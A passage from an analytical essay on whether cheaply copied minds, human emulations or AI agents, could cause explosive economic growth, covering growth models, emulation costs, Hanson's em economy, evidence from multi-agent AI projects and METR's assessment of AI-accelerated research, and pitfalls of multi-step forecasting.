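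Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger gains from a similar model. If machines take over 90 percent of equally important tasks and σ is 0.5, their formula gives a hundredfold rise in output, while Jones and Tonetti's gives a tenfold rise. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all the workers and equipment freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, which then get ten times as much of both. Jones and Tonetti's simple calculation leaves out this shift. The larger figure is more realistic about the long run, although retraining a programmer as a nurse takes years. Even a hundredfold rise means growth averaging over 30 percent a year only if it happens within about 18 years.

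Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread. When they base the simulation on American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

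The slower forecast is fragile. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' estimated lead over workers in yearly productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. In that case, their measure of the feedback's strength is 0.95, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. In their January 2026 version, ten weeks earlier, the baseline was above that threshold.

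Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, puts growth at 30 percent or more by 2040 because its author expects automation to come much sooner than Jones does. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which machines cannot easily replace workers at any given moment, but the range of tasks machines can do widens as data and capital build up. Output in that economy can still become infinite in a finite time. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth could accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

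The objection is weakest against the original Duplicator, whose copies are whole people and can rewire buildings or sit with patients. Land and energy would still be scarce, and so would time, since even a million biologists have to wait for a culture to grow. Digital people would face more weak links, because they would need robots for any physical work. AI systems would need robots too, and would also have to match people at every kind of thinking that research requires.

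### When software does the research

If AI systems do the research, better software can increase the number of researchers without new computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the amount of AI labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a program needs half as much computing power, twice as many copies can run on the same machines.

This changes the condition for an explosion. If the amount of computing is fixed, *L* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(1 − *b*). Growth then accelerates only if *b* is below 1. Software research would meet this condition if its *b* were 0.2, as in chip research, but not if it were about 3, as in research across the whole economy. In the second case, an explosion would also require a growing supply of computers.

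*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that the kind of software progress matters. Greater efficiency works like population growth, because it increases the number of automated researchers. Greater capability lets them do more kinds of work but does not add to their number, and in this model a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

More researchers may also achieve little without more computers for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this with data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In its main model, labour is a good substitute for computing, but in an alternative that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace computing. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about whether AI research could speed up on existing hardware.

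Larger models connect software research to the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes two kinds of feedback. Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other fields. This result depends on recent trends in AI continuing.

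Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the wider literature, put more weight on production. They conclude that machines able to do all the work of making goods, including more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if they did no research. Automating only research, with digital scientists but no robots, might not have that effect.

### What one copy would cost to run

The cost of a copy largely determines when growth would explode and whether anyone alive today would see it, but in the simple model it does not determine whether growth eventually explodes. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much of the brain's detail a program has to reproduce.

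Erdil and Besiroglu start from the estimate that 10^15 operations per second would match a human brain. At 2023 prices, they put the computing for one digital worker at about $15,000. They also reckon that all the world's computers at the time could have run at most 100 million such workers. Other estimates of the computing required change both figures in proportion:

| Operations per second | Where the estimate comes from | Cost per worker at 2023 prices | Workers the world's computers could have run |
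|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | best guess for matching the brain's inputs and outputs | $15,000 | 100 million |
| 10^16 | a higher estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu consider | $150,000 | 10 million |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, for a model of spiking neurons | $15 million | 100,000 |
| 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, with the currents in each cell's membrane | $150 billion | 10 |

The rows at 10^18 and 10^22 correspond to levels 4 and 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list, so going from level 4 to level 5 makes a copy ten thousand times more expensive. At $15 million, it might be worth copying the head of a large company, but hardly anyone else. At $150 billion, a copy would be a national prestige project.

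To see how much the price matters, Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy with no new ideas at all, which simply builds more digital workers and more machines. It would grow by more than 30 percent a year if

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people invest. At $15,000 a worker, they would have to invest about 20 percent, which is typical of Western countries. At $150,000, they would have to invest everything and eat nothing. The calculation leaves out the price of robots, and it assumes that a huge demand for chips would not make chips more expensive.

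But computing is getting cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that its price halves about every two and a half years. If that continued, a $15 million copy would cost $15,000 after about 25 years, and a $150 billion copy would fall to the same price after about 58 years. Scanning would add to the cost but matters less. If a first human connectome cost $100 billion, as Schons suggests, and led to a million working copies, each copy's share would be $100,000.

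### Hanson's economy of emulations

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to work out how an economy of copied people would function. Hanson assumes that whole brain emulations, which he calls "ems", become cheap before anyone designs AI of similar ability from scratch. He also assumes that nobody understands ems well enough to redesign them much and that governments do little to restrict them. He then applies standard results from economics, physics, psychology and other fields to predict many features of em society, from wages to the layout of cities.

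The book's argument about wages is its best-supported part. If an employer can run a copy of a skilled worker for $15,000 a year and her work is worth $100,000, the employer will make another copy. Rivals will do the same until an additional copy produces barely more than it costs to run. Wages therefore fall to about the cost of computing, energy and cooling. Since employers can copy whoever is best at a job, Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working, but those who own land, shares or computers become very rich.

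The argument is sound for a world where copies are cheap, unlimited and free to compete. It is less clear that wages would keep falling. In the model with scarce land, an extra copy's earnings are proportional to *A*/*L*ᵃ, which also determines how fast the population grows. When growth explodes, that ratio rises, and wages rise with it unless copies become cheap enough for their numbers to grow faster than ideas do. Trammell and Korinek also find that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

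Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month. He bases this mainly on two earlier changes in the pace of growth. By his estimates, humanity's output doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Each change made growth roughly 60 to 250 times faster. Another change of that size would bring the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson also considers how quickly factories could make copies of themselves.

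Two earlier changes are a very small sample, and neither involved copying workers. Hanson's own formal model from 2001, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, produced much slower growth. The rate rose from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing was then improving, which would double the economy about every two years. The monthly figure is therefore better understood as a guess from history than as a consequence of the economics in the rest of the book.

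Other critics have questioned the kind of society Hanson describes. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that employers would copy the most obedient people they could find, so ems would be more like slaves than workers in a competitive market. The blogger Scott Alexander thought ems would not stay so human for long, because people who could run minds as software would soon learn to edit them. Hanson's assumption about governments may matter just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold back such a valuable technology for decades, and note that Britain failed to stop its industrial machines and skilled workers from leaving between the 1780s and the 1840s. But a law could change Hanson's forecast without banning copying, for example by making employers pay for each em's retirement.

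## What do AI systems that can already be copied show?

Nobody can copy a person, but AI companies already run many copies of the same model at once. A model is a file of numbers, so a company with enough computers can start a thousand copies almost as easily as one. Karnofsky thinks advanced AI could take the Duplicator's place, so today's copies are the closest thing to data on how easy copying affects growth. Teams of copies have finished some very large projects in days, but it is much less clear how much adding copies increases output.

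### Two very long proofs

The most impressive results come from formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in the programming language Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the formalisation was expected to take years and was completed in 11 days.

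AI agents did the work. These are models that use tools and work through a task over many steps. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes that project and a later experiment in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again. In October, the company Axiom Math released an even larger formalisation. It covers the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) lists 34 noteworthy places where the team had to depart from the published arguments.

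| Project | Agents | Human direction | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September | dozens | one researcher | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat, repeated | 1,000 | none during the run | 28.7 hours | about 1.9 million |
| Finite simple groups | dozens | Axiom's engineers and mathematicians | 24 days | 43.1 million |

People contributed more than the table suggests. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors, and the agents started from a plan based on the published literature. The 1,000 agents in the second Fermat run received a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results already proved in the first run.

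The second run took about a ninth as long as the first. If "dozens" means 50, it had twenty times as many agents and used about twice as many agent-hours, which would be a very efficient use of extra copies. But its agents also had a newer model and the earlier results, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much of the speedup came from having more agents.

The second run is better evidence that copies can be cheap. Its agents wrote about 2 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so a customer would have paid about $80,000 for the writing. The tokens the agents read would cost an additional $8 per million. Even several times $80,000 would be modest for work that might have taken a group of mathematicians years.

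Formalisation suits large teams unusually well. Lean automatically rejects faulty proofs, and agents can work on separate parts because people have already found the overall argument. Dividing the work is harder when nobody knows what the overall argument would be. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a public attempt on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. After about twenty hours, the agents had proved 457 minor results, but Maier saw no sign that they were closer to an answer.

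Twenty hours is a very short trial for a question that has been open since 1971, and AI can solve open problems. Anthropic reports that its newest models solved two in black hole physics. But counting proved results is a poor way to measure progress when nobody knows which results an answer would need.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand workers

Some work has to be done in order, which limits how much time running tasks in parallel can save. A team at Tsinghua University and its collaborators used an AI system called FormaTheoria to formalise four major theorems from the classification of finite simple groups. 韩 (Han, 2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the system took about seven months, while 15 people had needed six years to formalise just one of the four. But running independent tasks in parallel made the system only 4.2 times faster than running them one after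 another.

The structure of the proof helps to explain why. The proof contains 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each depends on the one before has 458 levels. If every statement took equally long to prove, and agents couldn't start one until the statements it depended on were proved, one agent would need 30,298 steps and an unlimited number of agents would still need 458. A team could therefore be at most about 66 times as fast as one agent. Mathematicians can avoid some of the waiting by assuming a result and proving it later, but a biologist who needs to see how a cell culture develops has to wait for it to develop.

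Teams also have to coordinate. A team of *n* workers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, which is 28 pairs for 8 workers and 499,500 for 1,000. In the second Fermat run, Anthropic put one agent in charge of the other 999 and gave them all a shared database for claiming tasks and recording results. In the first project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. Martin credits Prove2Me, a platform that showed agents which parts of the proof were ready to work on, with solving this problem.

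Copies have a further problem that ordinary teams have to a lesser degree, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* workers each estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two workers' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers is then as accurate as averaging the answers of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent workers. If ρ is 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1,000 copies are worth about 5 independent workers, and adding a million more would hardly help. The formula applies to judgement, such as guessing which experiment will work. It matters much less in formalisation, because Lean catches a faulty proof however many copies believe it.

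### What controlled experiments found

To find out when teams help, researchers have to give teams and single agents the same task under the same conditions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

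When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, errors multiplied 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance.

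These results are weaker evidence against the Duplicator argument than they look, because Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with. This is the right comparison for a company deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but it does not test Karnofsky's question of what happens when a society adds more workers and more computers to run them.

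In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build the same web applications, and let the budget grow with the team. The number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents. They call this the most efficient size, but the total number of tokens kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens to produce an application. A larger team would be worthwhile only if it worked faster or better, which tokens per agent don't measure.

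*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of teams. It compared agents that shared their findings with the same number working alone. On a set of unfamiliar puzzles, the communicating teams solved up to four times as many as the independent agents, and their advantage grew with team size. Four agents working together also compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent attempts and 2,461 for the best human entry.

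The advantage came from sharing breakthroughs, so that once one agent discovered something, the others didn't have to repeat the search. It depended on plenty of computing power and a clear measure of progress. Without them, independent agents sometimes did better. This fits the rest of the evidence, since formalisers working in Lean have an unusually clear measure of progress, while the agents working on P versus NP couldn't tell whether they were getting closer.

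### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Karnofsky's feedback loop requires AI labour not just to finish projects but to produce better or cheaper AI, which then supplies more labour. The most direct test of this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It also interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

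METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index of scores on many tests, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

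METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Combined with the central estimate, that guess implies that Anthropic's progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

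Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding is especially relevant to the growth step, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

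Doubling progress may require much more than doubling research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through better software and more computing. If better software supplied a share *s* of past progress, software has to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double total progress without faster growth in computing. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3.

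Software research needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, its pace is proportional to the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the same model, making progress four times as fast would require software to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast, which would take about 30 to 50 times as much labour, even before allowing for harder ideas.

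The estimate depends on a simple model, but it roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the effect of AI on their own work at about 12 times. Such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and how it framed its questions. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much it helps them.

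The assessment is good evidence that AI labour speeds up the research that produces better AI. It doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, which depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. A single rise in the rate of progress fits both a lasting acceleration and a one-off gain. A further doubling that took less time than the last, with computing and human staff growing no faster than before, would be better evidence. The assessment also can't separate the effect of more copies from that of better models, because Anthropic gained both at once.

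### Why the wider economy has not sped up

National statistics show no comparable acceleration. Output per hour in American businesses has grown by an average of about 2.1 percent a year since the late 1940s, a rate at which it doubles about every 33 years. A growth rate twice as high would be easy to notice.

A model can score higher on tests without anyone using it to produce more, so slow adoption is one possible explanation for the gap between the two measurements. Suppose that 16 percent of employees used AI at work every day. If each of them had become 10 percent more productive over two years and nobody else had gained anything, national productivity growth would have been about 0.8 percentage points a year higher. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide an effect of that size.

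The other explanation is that some work can't be sped up much, however widely people use AI. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this to programming. If programmers spend half their time on tasks other than writing code, and those tasks strictly limit what they can finish, even instant coding would at most double their output. This is Jones and Tonetti's weak-link argument on a smaller scale, and the limit could last until machines can do those other tasks too.

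If slow adoption is the problem, companies that already use AI for everything they can should be pulling far ahead, and national productivity should rise as others copy them. If the bottlenecks are lasting, even those companies should see their gains level off. Anthropic is probably among the most thorough users of AI, so slow adoption is a poor explanation for its results. If Cotra is right that a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled its rate of progress, bottlenecks already matter there. That is still a large gain, but it suggests that output will rise much more slowly than the supply of AI labour.

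### From copied models to copied people

These results are not evidence about whether anyone could measure or reproduce a brain. The Fermat team would have done equally well if brains were impossible to copy. AI tools can help with measurement, as PATHFINDER does when it traces neurons, but that doesn't depend on running a thousand copies of them. The price of running a model also doesn't indicate how much an emulation would cost.

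The limits on teams of AI copies should also apply to teams of copied people, since they come from the work or from copying itself. A thousand copies of Jennifer Doudna would share her training and blind spots, and would have to wait for the same cell cultures. An employer could reduce shared errors by copying people who disagree with one another.

When each step of a task depends on the one before it, a faster worker finishes sooner, while additional workers may have to wait their turn. Anthropic already sells a mode in which its newest models generate text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. A digital person who ran faster than a biological one would have the same advantage in desk work, but not while waiting for an experiment to finish.

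Copied people might also work together better than today's agents do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but struggle as long-lasting colleagues with goals of their own. People have a lifetime's practice at working with such colleagues, and an employer could copy a whole team that already worked well together. But an AI company can start a thousand agents for a day and stop them when their task is finished, without paying them wages or asking whether they agree, while an employer might have to pay copied people and get their consent.

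## How much confidence does a chain of assumptions deserve?

The growth forecast about digital people needs four of the six steps: measurement, fidelity, cheap copies and growth. If any of them fails, so does the forecast, which therefore can't be more probable than its weakest step and is usually much less so. To combine the steps, one multiplies their probabilities, estimating each on the supposition that the earlier ones have succeeded:

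P(forecast) = P(measurement) × P(fidelity, given measurement) × P(cheap copies, given both) × P(growth, given all three)

If each step has an 80 percent chance of being right, the forecast has a 41 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it has a 6 percent chance. These inputs are illustrative, like those in the calculations below, because nobody knows how to measure them. But even a reader who gives every step an 80 percent chance should expect the forecast to fail.

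### Adding a second route

Advanced AI could produce the same growth without anyone copying a brain. Suppose the first two steps each have an 80 percent chance, so brain copying has a 64 percent chance of succeeding. Suppose also that AI has a 60 percent chance of becoming able to do nearly all research work, and that the two routes are independent. The chance that both fail is 0.36 × 0.40, or 14.4 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 85.6 percent. Either route still needs cheap copies and growth, which together have a 64 percent chance, so the forecast has a probability of 0.856 × 0.64, or about 55 percent.

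| Assumption | Brain copying | Advanced AI | Cheap copies and growth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 64% | 60% | 64% | 55% |
| Measurement and fidelity at 50% each | 25% | 60% | 64% | 45% |
| Brain copying impossible | 0% | 60% | 64% | 38% |
| Advanced AI very likely | 64% | 90% | 64% | 62% |
| Cheap copies and growth at 50% each | 64% | 60% | 25% | 21% |

The forecast depends most on the assumptions about cheap copies and growth, because both routes, copying a brain and building the AI, require them. With the starting figures, the forecast could not exceed 64 percent even if one of these routes were certain to succeed.

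The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Karnofsky expects digital people within decades mainly because AI might speed up neuroscience. Suppose brain copying has a 90 percent chance of success if advanced AI arrives and a 25 percent chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance is still 64 percent, but it now succeeds mostly in futures where advanced AI also arrives. The chance that at least one route works therefore falls to 70 percent, which lowers the forecast from 55 to 45 percent.

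Another correction would raise the estimate. Companies can already copy AI models cheaply, so this step is more likely to hold for AI than for emulations, whose running costs are extremely uncertain. Raising its probability from 80 to 95 percent for AI alone would lift the original 55 percent to about 62.

None of these figures has a date attached. Someone could give the forecast a 55 percent chance of ever coming true and almost no chance of coming true by 2050.

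### When a story makes a forecast feel likelier

One prediction is that the world economy will be doubling every year by 2070. A longer prediction adds that AI will learn to trace neurons, a company will scan a few hundred gifted volunteers, and millions of their copies will go to work, causing this growth. The longer prediction can't be more probable, since every future in which it comes true is also one in which the shorter prediction comes true. Many people would still find it more believable because it explains how the growth comes about. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

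Fiction about copied minds can make a detailed future seem more probable than it is. Karnofsky's sketch of Alice, who has her brain sliced and then chats with a sceptical friend by video, makes uploading easy to picture, but each added detail makes that exact future less probable. A story can still give a reader good reason to raise her estimate if it describes a way of reaching the outcome that she had not thought of. She should then raise her estimate of uploading in general at least as much as her estimate of the specific story.

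The remedy is to take the story apart and multiply, as in the calculation above. Unfortunately, multiplying has its own trap.

### When a list of steps makes a forecast look hopeless

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50 percent chance, which makes about 2 percent for all six. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, revisited the estimate after Trump had passed four stages. With two left, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

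Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and attributes it to three mistakes. People don't revise their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look impossible.

The first mistake is easy to make with brains. Suppose there is an even chance that the brain is "simple", meaning that a fairly coarse level of detail is enough to reproduce it. In that case measurement, fidelity and cheap copies each have a 90 percent chance. If the brain is "complex", each has a 10 percent chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is

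½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5 percent

which is nearly three times as high. If researchers have managed to measure a brain, it is probably simple, and the chance of fidelity rises to 82 percent. If they have achieved fidelity as well, the chance of cheap copies rises to 89 percent. Someone who keeps writing down 50 percent has forgotten what the earlier successes would have taught her.

The preference for middling numbers distorts a forecast when people split its steps further. If someone divides each of the four steps into five parts and gives every part a 90 percent chance, which sounds generous, the forecast drops to 12 percent. To keep a step at 80 percent, its five parts would need to average almost 96 percent. Many people are uncomfortable giving a figure that high, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence.

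Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people never reason in stages. His harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead to revive them later, will work. Kaufman replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps, that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he would be delighted to be wrong. He also asked for more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. This was a fair request because Yudkowsky had picked Silver's estimate after it failed, and events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. In the discussion that followed, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

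But another participant found a weakness in Kaufman's defence. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that a patient would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. Success would therefore be very surprising, and one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and competent industry, which would also be more likely to work out how to revive people. Adjusting estimates in this way for about thirty steps in a row is hard, even for someone who knows he should.

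The multiplication is correct, but the estimates that go into it may be wrong. A forecaster can reduce this risk by keeping the list short and merging steps that would succeed or fail for the same reason. Before estimating a later step, she can describe the world in which the earlier ones have worked, including who paid for them and what they discovered. She can also estimate the probability of the whole forecast directly before multiplying. If the direct estimate is 40 percent and the product is 5 percent, at least one of them is wrong, and looking for the mistake will probably teach her more than averaging the two.

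A sceptic can make a forecast look unlikely by listing many steps, and an enthusiast can do the reverse by listing many routes. Ten independent routes with a 10 percent chance each would give a 65 percent chance that at least one works, so a forecaster should be as careful about adding routes as about adding steps.

### Ten years to a human brain

Past forecasts whose dates have arrived provide a check on such estimates. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist then leading a Swiss effort to simulate pieces of rat brain, told a conference in Oxford in 2009 that it would be possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, which Markram had championed and at first led. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management, and the project's leaders later played down the goal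 of simulating a whole human brain. By the time the project ended in 2023, at a cost of about €600 million, it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared computing services for neuroscientists and computers with brain-inspired chips, but not a working simulation of a human brain.

How wrong Markram was depends on what would have counted as success. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters of graphics processors have since run networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain. These networks approximate the brain's size but not its connections, because nobody has a wiring map of a human brain. If Markram meant something that works like a person's brain, his date was wrong, and nobody can yet say by how much.

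The failure of his ten-year forecast from 2009 is weak evidence about how far away emulation is. The forecast would have failed whether emulation was fifty years away or impossible, so the likelihood ratio between those two views is 1. The failure is better evidence about forecasters, and a reason to distrust short deadlines from people who are raising money to meet them.

### Where the date 2064 comes from

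Writers on emulation often quote the year 2064. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, for example, gives it as the median prediction of Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. The figure of 2064 comes from a computer model that Sandberg (2014) described in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*.

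A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. Sandberg used one to generate 100,000 possible futures. For each future, the model drew the level of detail an emulation would need, usually close to that of electrical currents in cell membranes, and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also drew a future course for the price of computing, based on past prices. Serious work on scanning began within 30 years and took about a decade, give or take a decade. The time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model varied much more. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

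Half of Sandberg's successful futures reached emulation before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4 percent did so before 2040. The 2064 date applies only "if it ever arrives", a condition people easily omit when they quote it. In 20 percent of his futures, computers never became powerful enough. Including those futures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40 percent and moves the halfway point some years later. Sandberg also assumed that brains are computable and that somebody can work out how to interpret a scan, and he did not estimate the chance that either assumption is false.

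The date is sensitive to how he projected computing prices. An earlier version of the paper used a different set of past prices and gave a median of 2059, but 51 percent of its futures never got there. When he assumed that prices would keep falling exponentially and never level off, the median moved to 2115. Removing this limit on progress made the date later because the exponential curve followed the slow trend of many decades and missed the faster improvement after 2000.

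Hanson criticised the earlier version on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He objected that in Sandberg's curves the price of computing stopped falling permanently around 2040, which he called "crazy implausible", and that the money available for a project never grew. These are good objections to the share of futures in which emulation never arrives but, as the figure of 2115 shows, they don't establish that the median was too late.

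Sandberg described his model as mostly a way of combining his own guessed probability distributions, and advised taking the results "with a great deal of salt". The model is useful for showing which guesses matter. In the simulated futures where emulation succeeded, hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. If hardware is the obstacle, the world should get plenty of warning, because researchers will emulate small animals long before they can emulate a human. If neuroscience is the obstacle, success could come suddenly after decades in which the field seemed stuck, and computers would already be powerful enough to run many copies at once.

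### Hard work and new ideas

Forecasters of AI have a longer record. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would match human abilities. The predictions often differed by fifty years, and the most common was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could test it on 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

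The study became known for another, mistaken result, that experts' predictions could not be told apart from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who made them, 54 percent of those by researchers working on general AI gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers. People who expect general AI soon may be more likely to choose it as a career, which is a reason to be cautious about the opinions of people who work on emulation too.

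The study's distinction between grind and insight is more useful. Some goals need only hard work and money, and people can predict fairly well when those will be reached. Others need a new idea, and Armstrong and Sotala doubted that anyone could predict when it would come. They criticised forecasters who expected AI as soon as computers reached a certain power, because these forecasters often failed to show that no new ideas were needed. But they considered Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap one of the few to argue convincingly that its goal required only grind, and they credited it for predictions that people could test along the way.

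One of the roadmap's predictions was that computers powerful enough for a model of spiking neurons would arrive in 2019, if computing kept improving at its usual pace. Such a model takes 10^18 operations per second by the roadmap's own estimate. The world's fastest supercomputer did not officially reach that speed until 2022, so the predicted date was at least three years too early.

The broader judgement that emulation needs only sustained, routine work now looks half right. Mapping has advanced like a large engineering project, with steadily falling prices, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neuroscientists can record about a hundred times as much data from living brains as they could in 2008. But nobody can yet reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure, or say how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg treated this part as open-ended in 2014. He argued that nobody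 can predict how long such a problem will take by comparing it with similar ones, because most of the work is done by the time people know what kind of problem it is.

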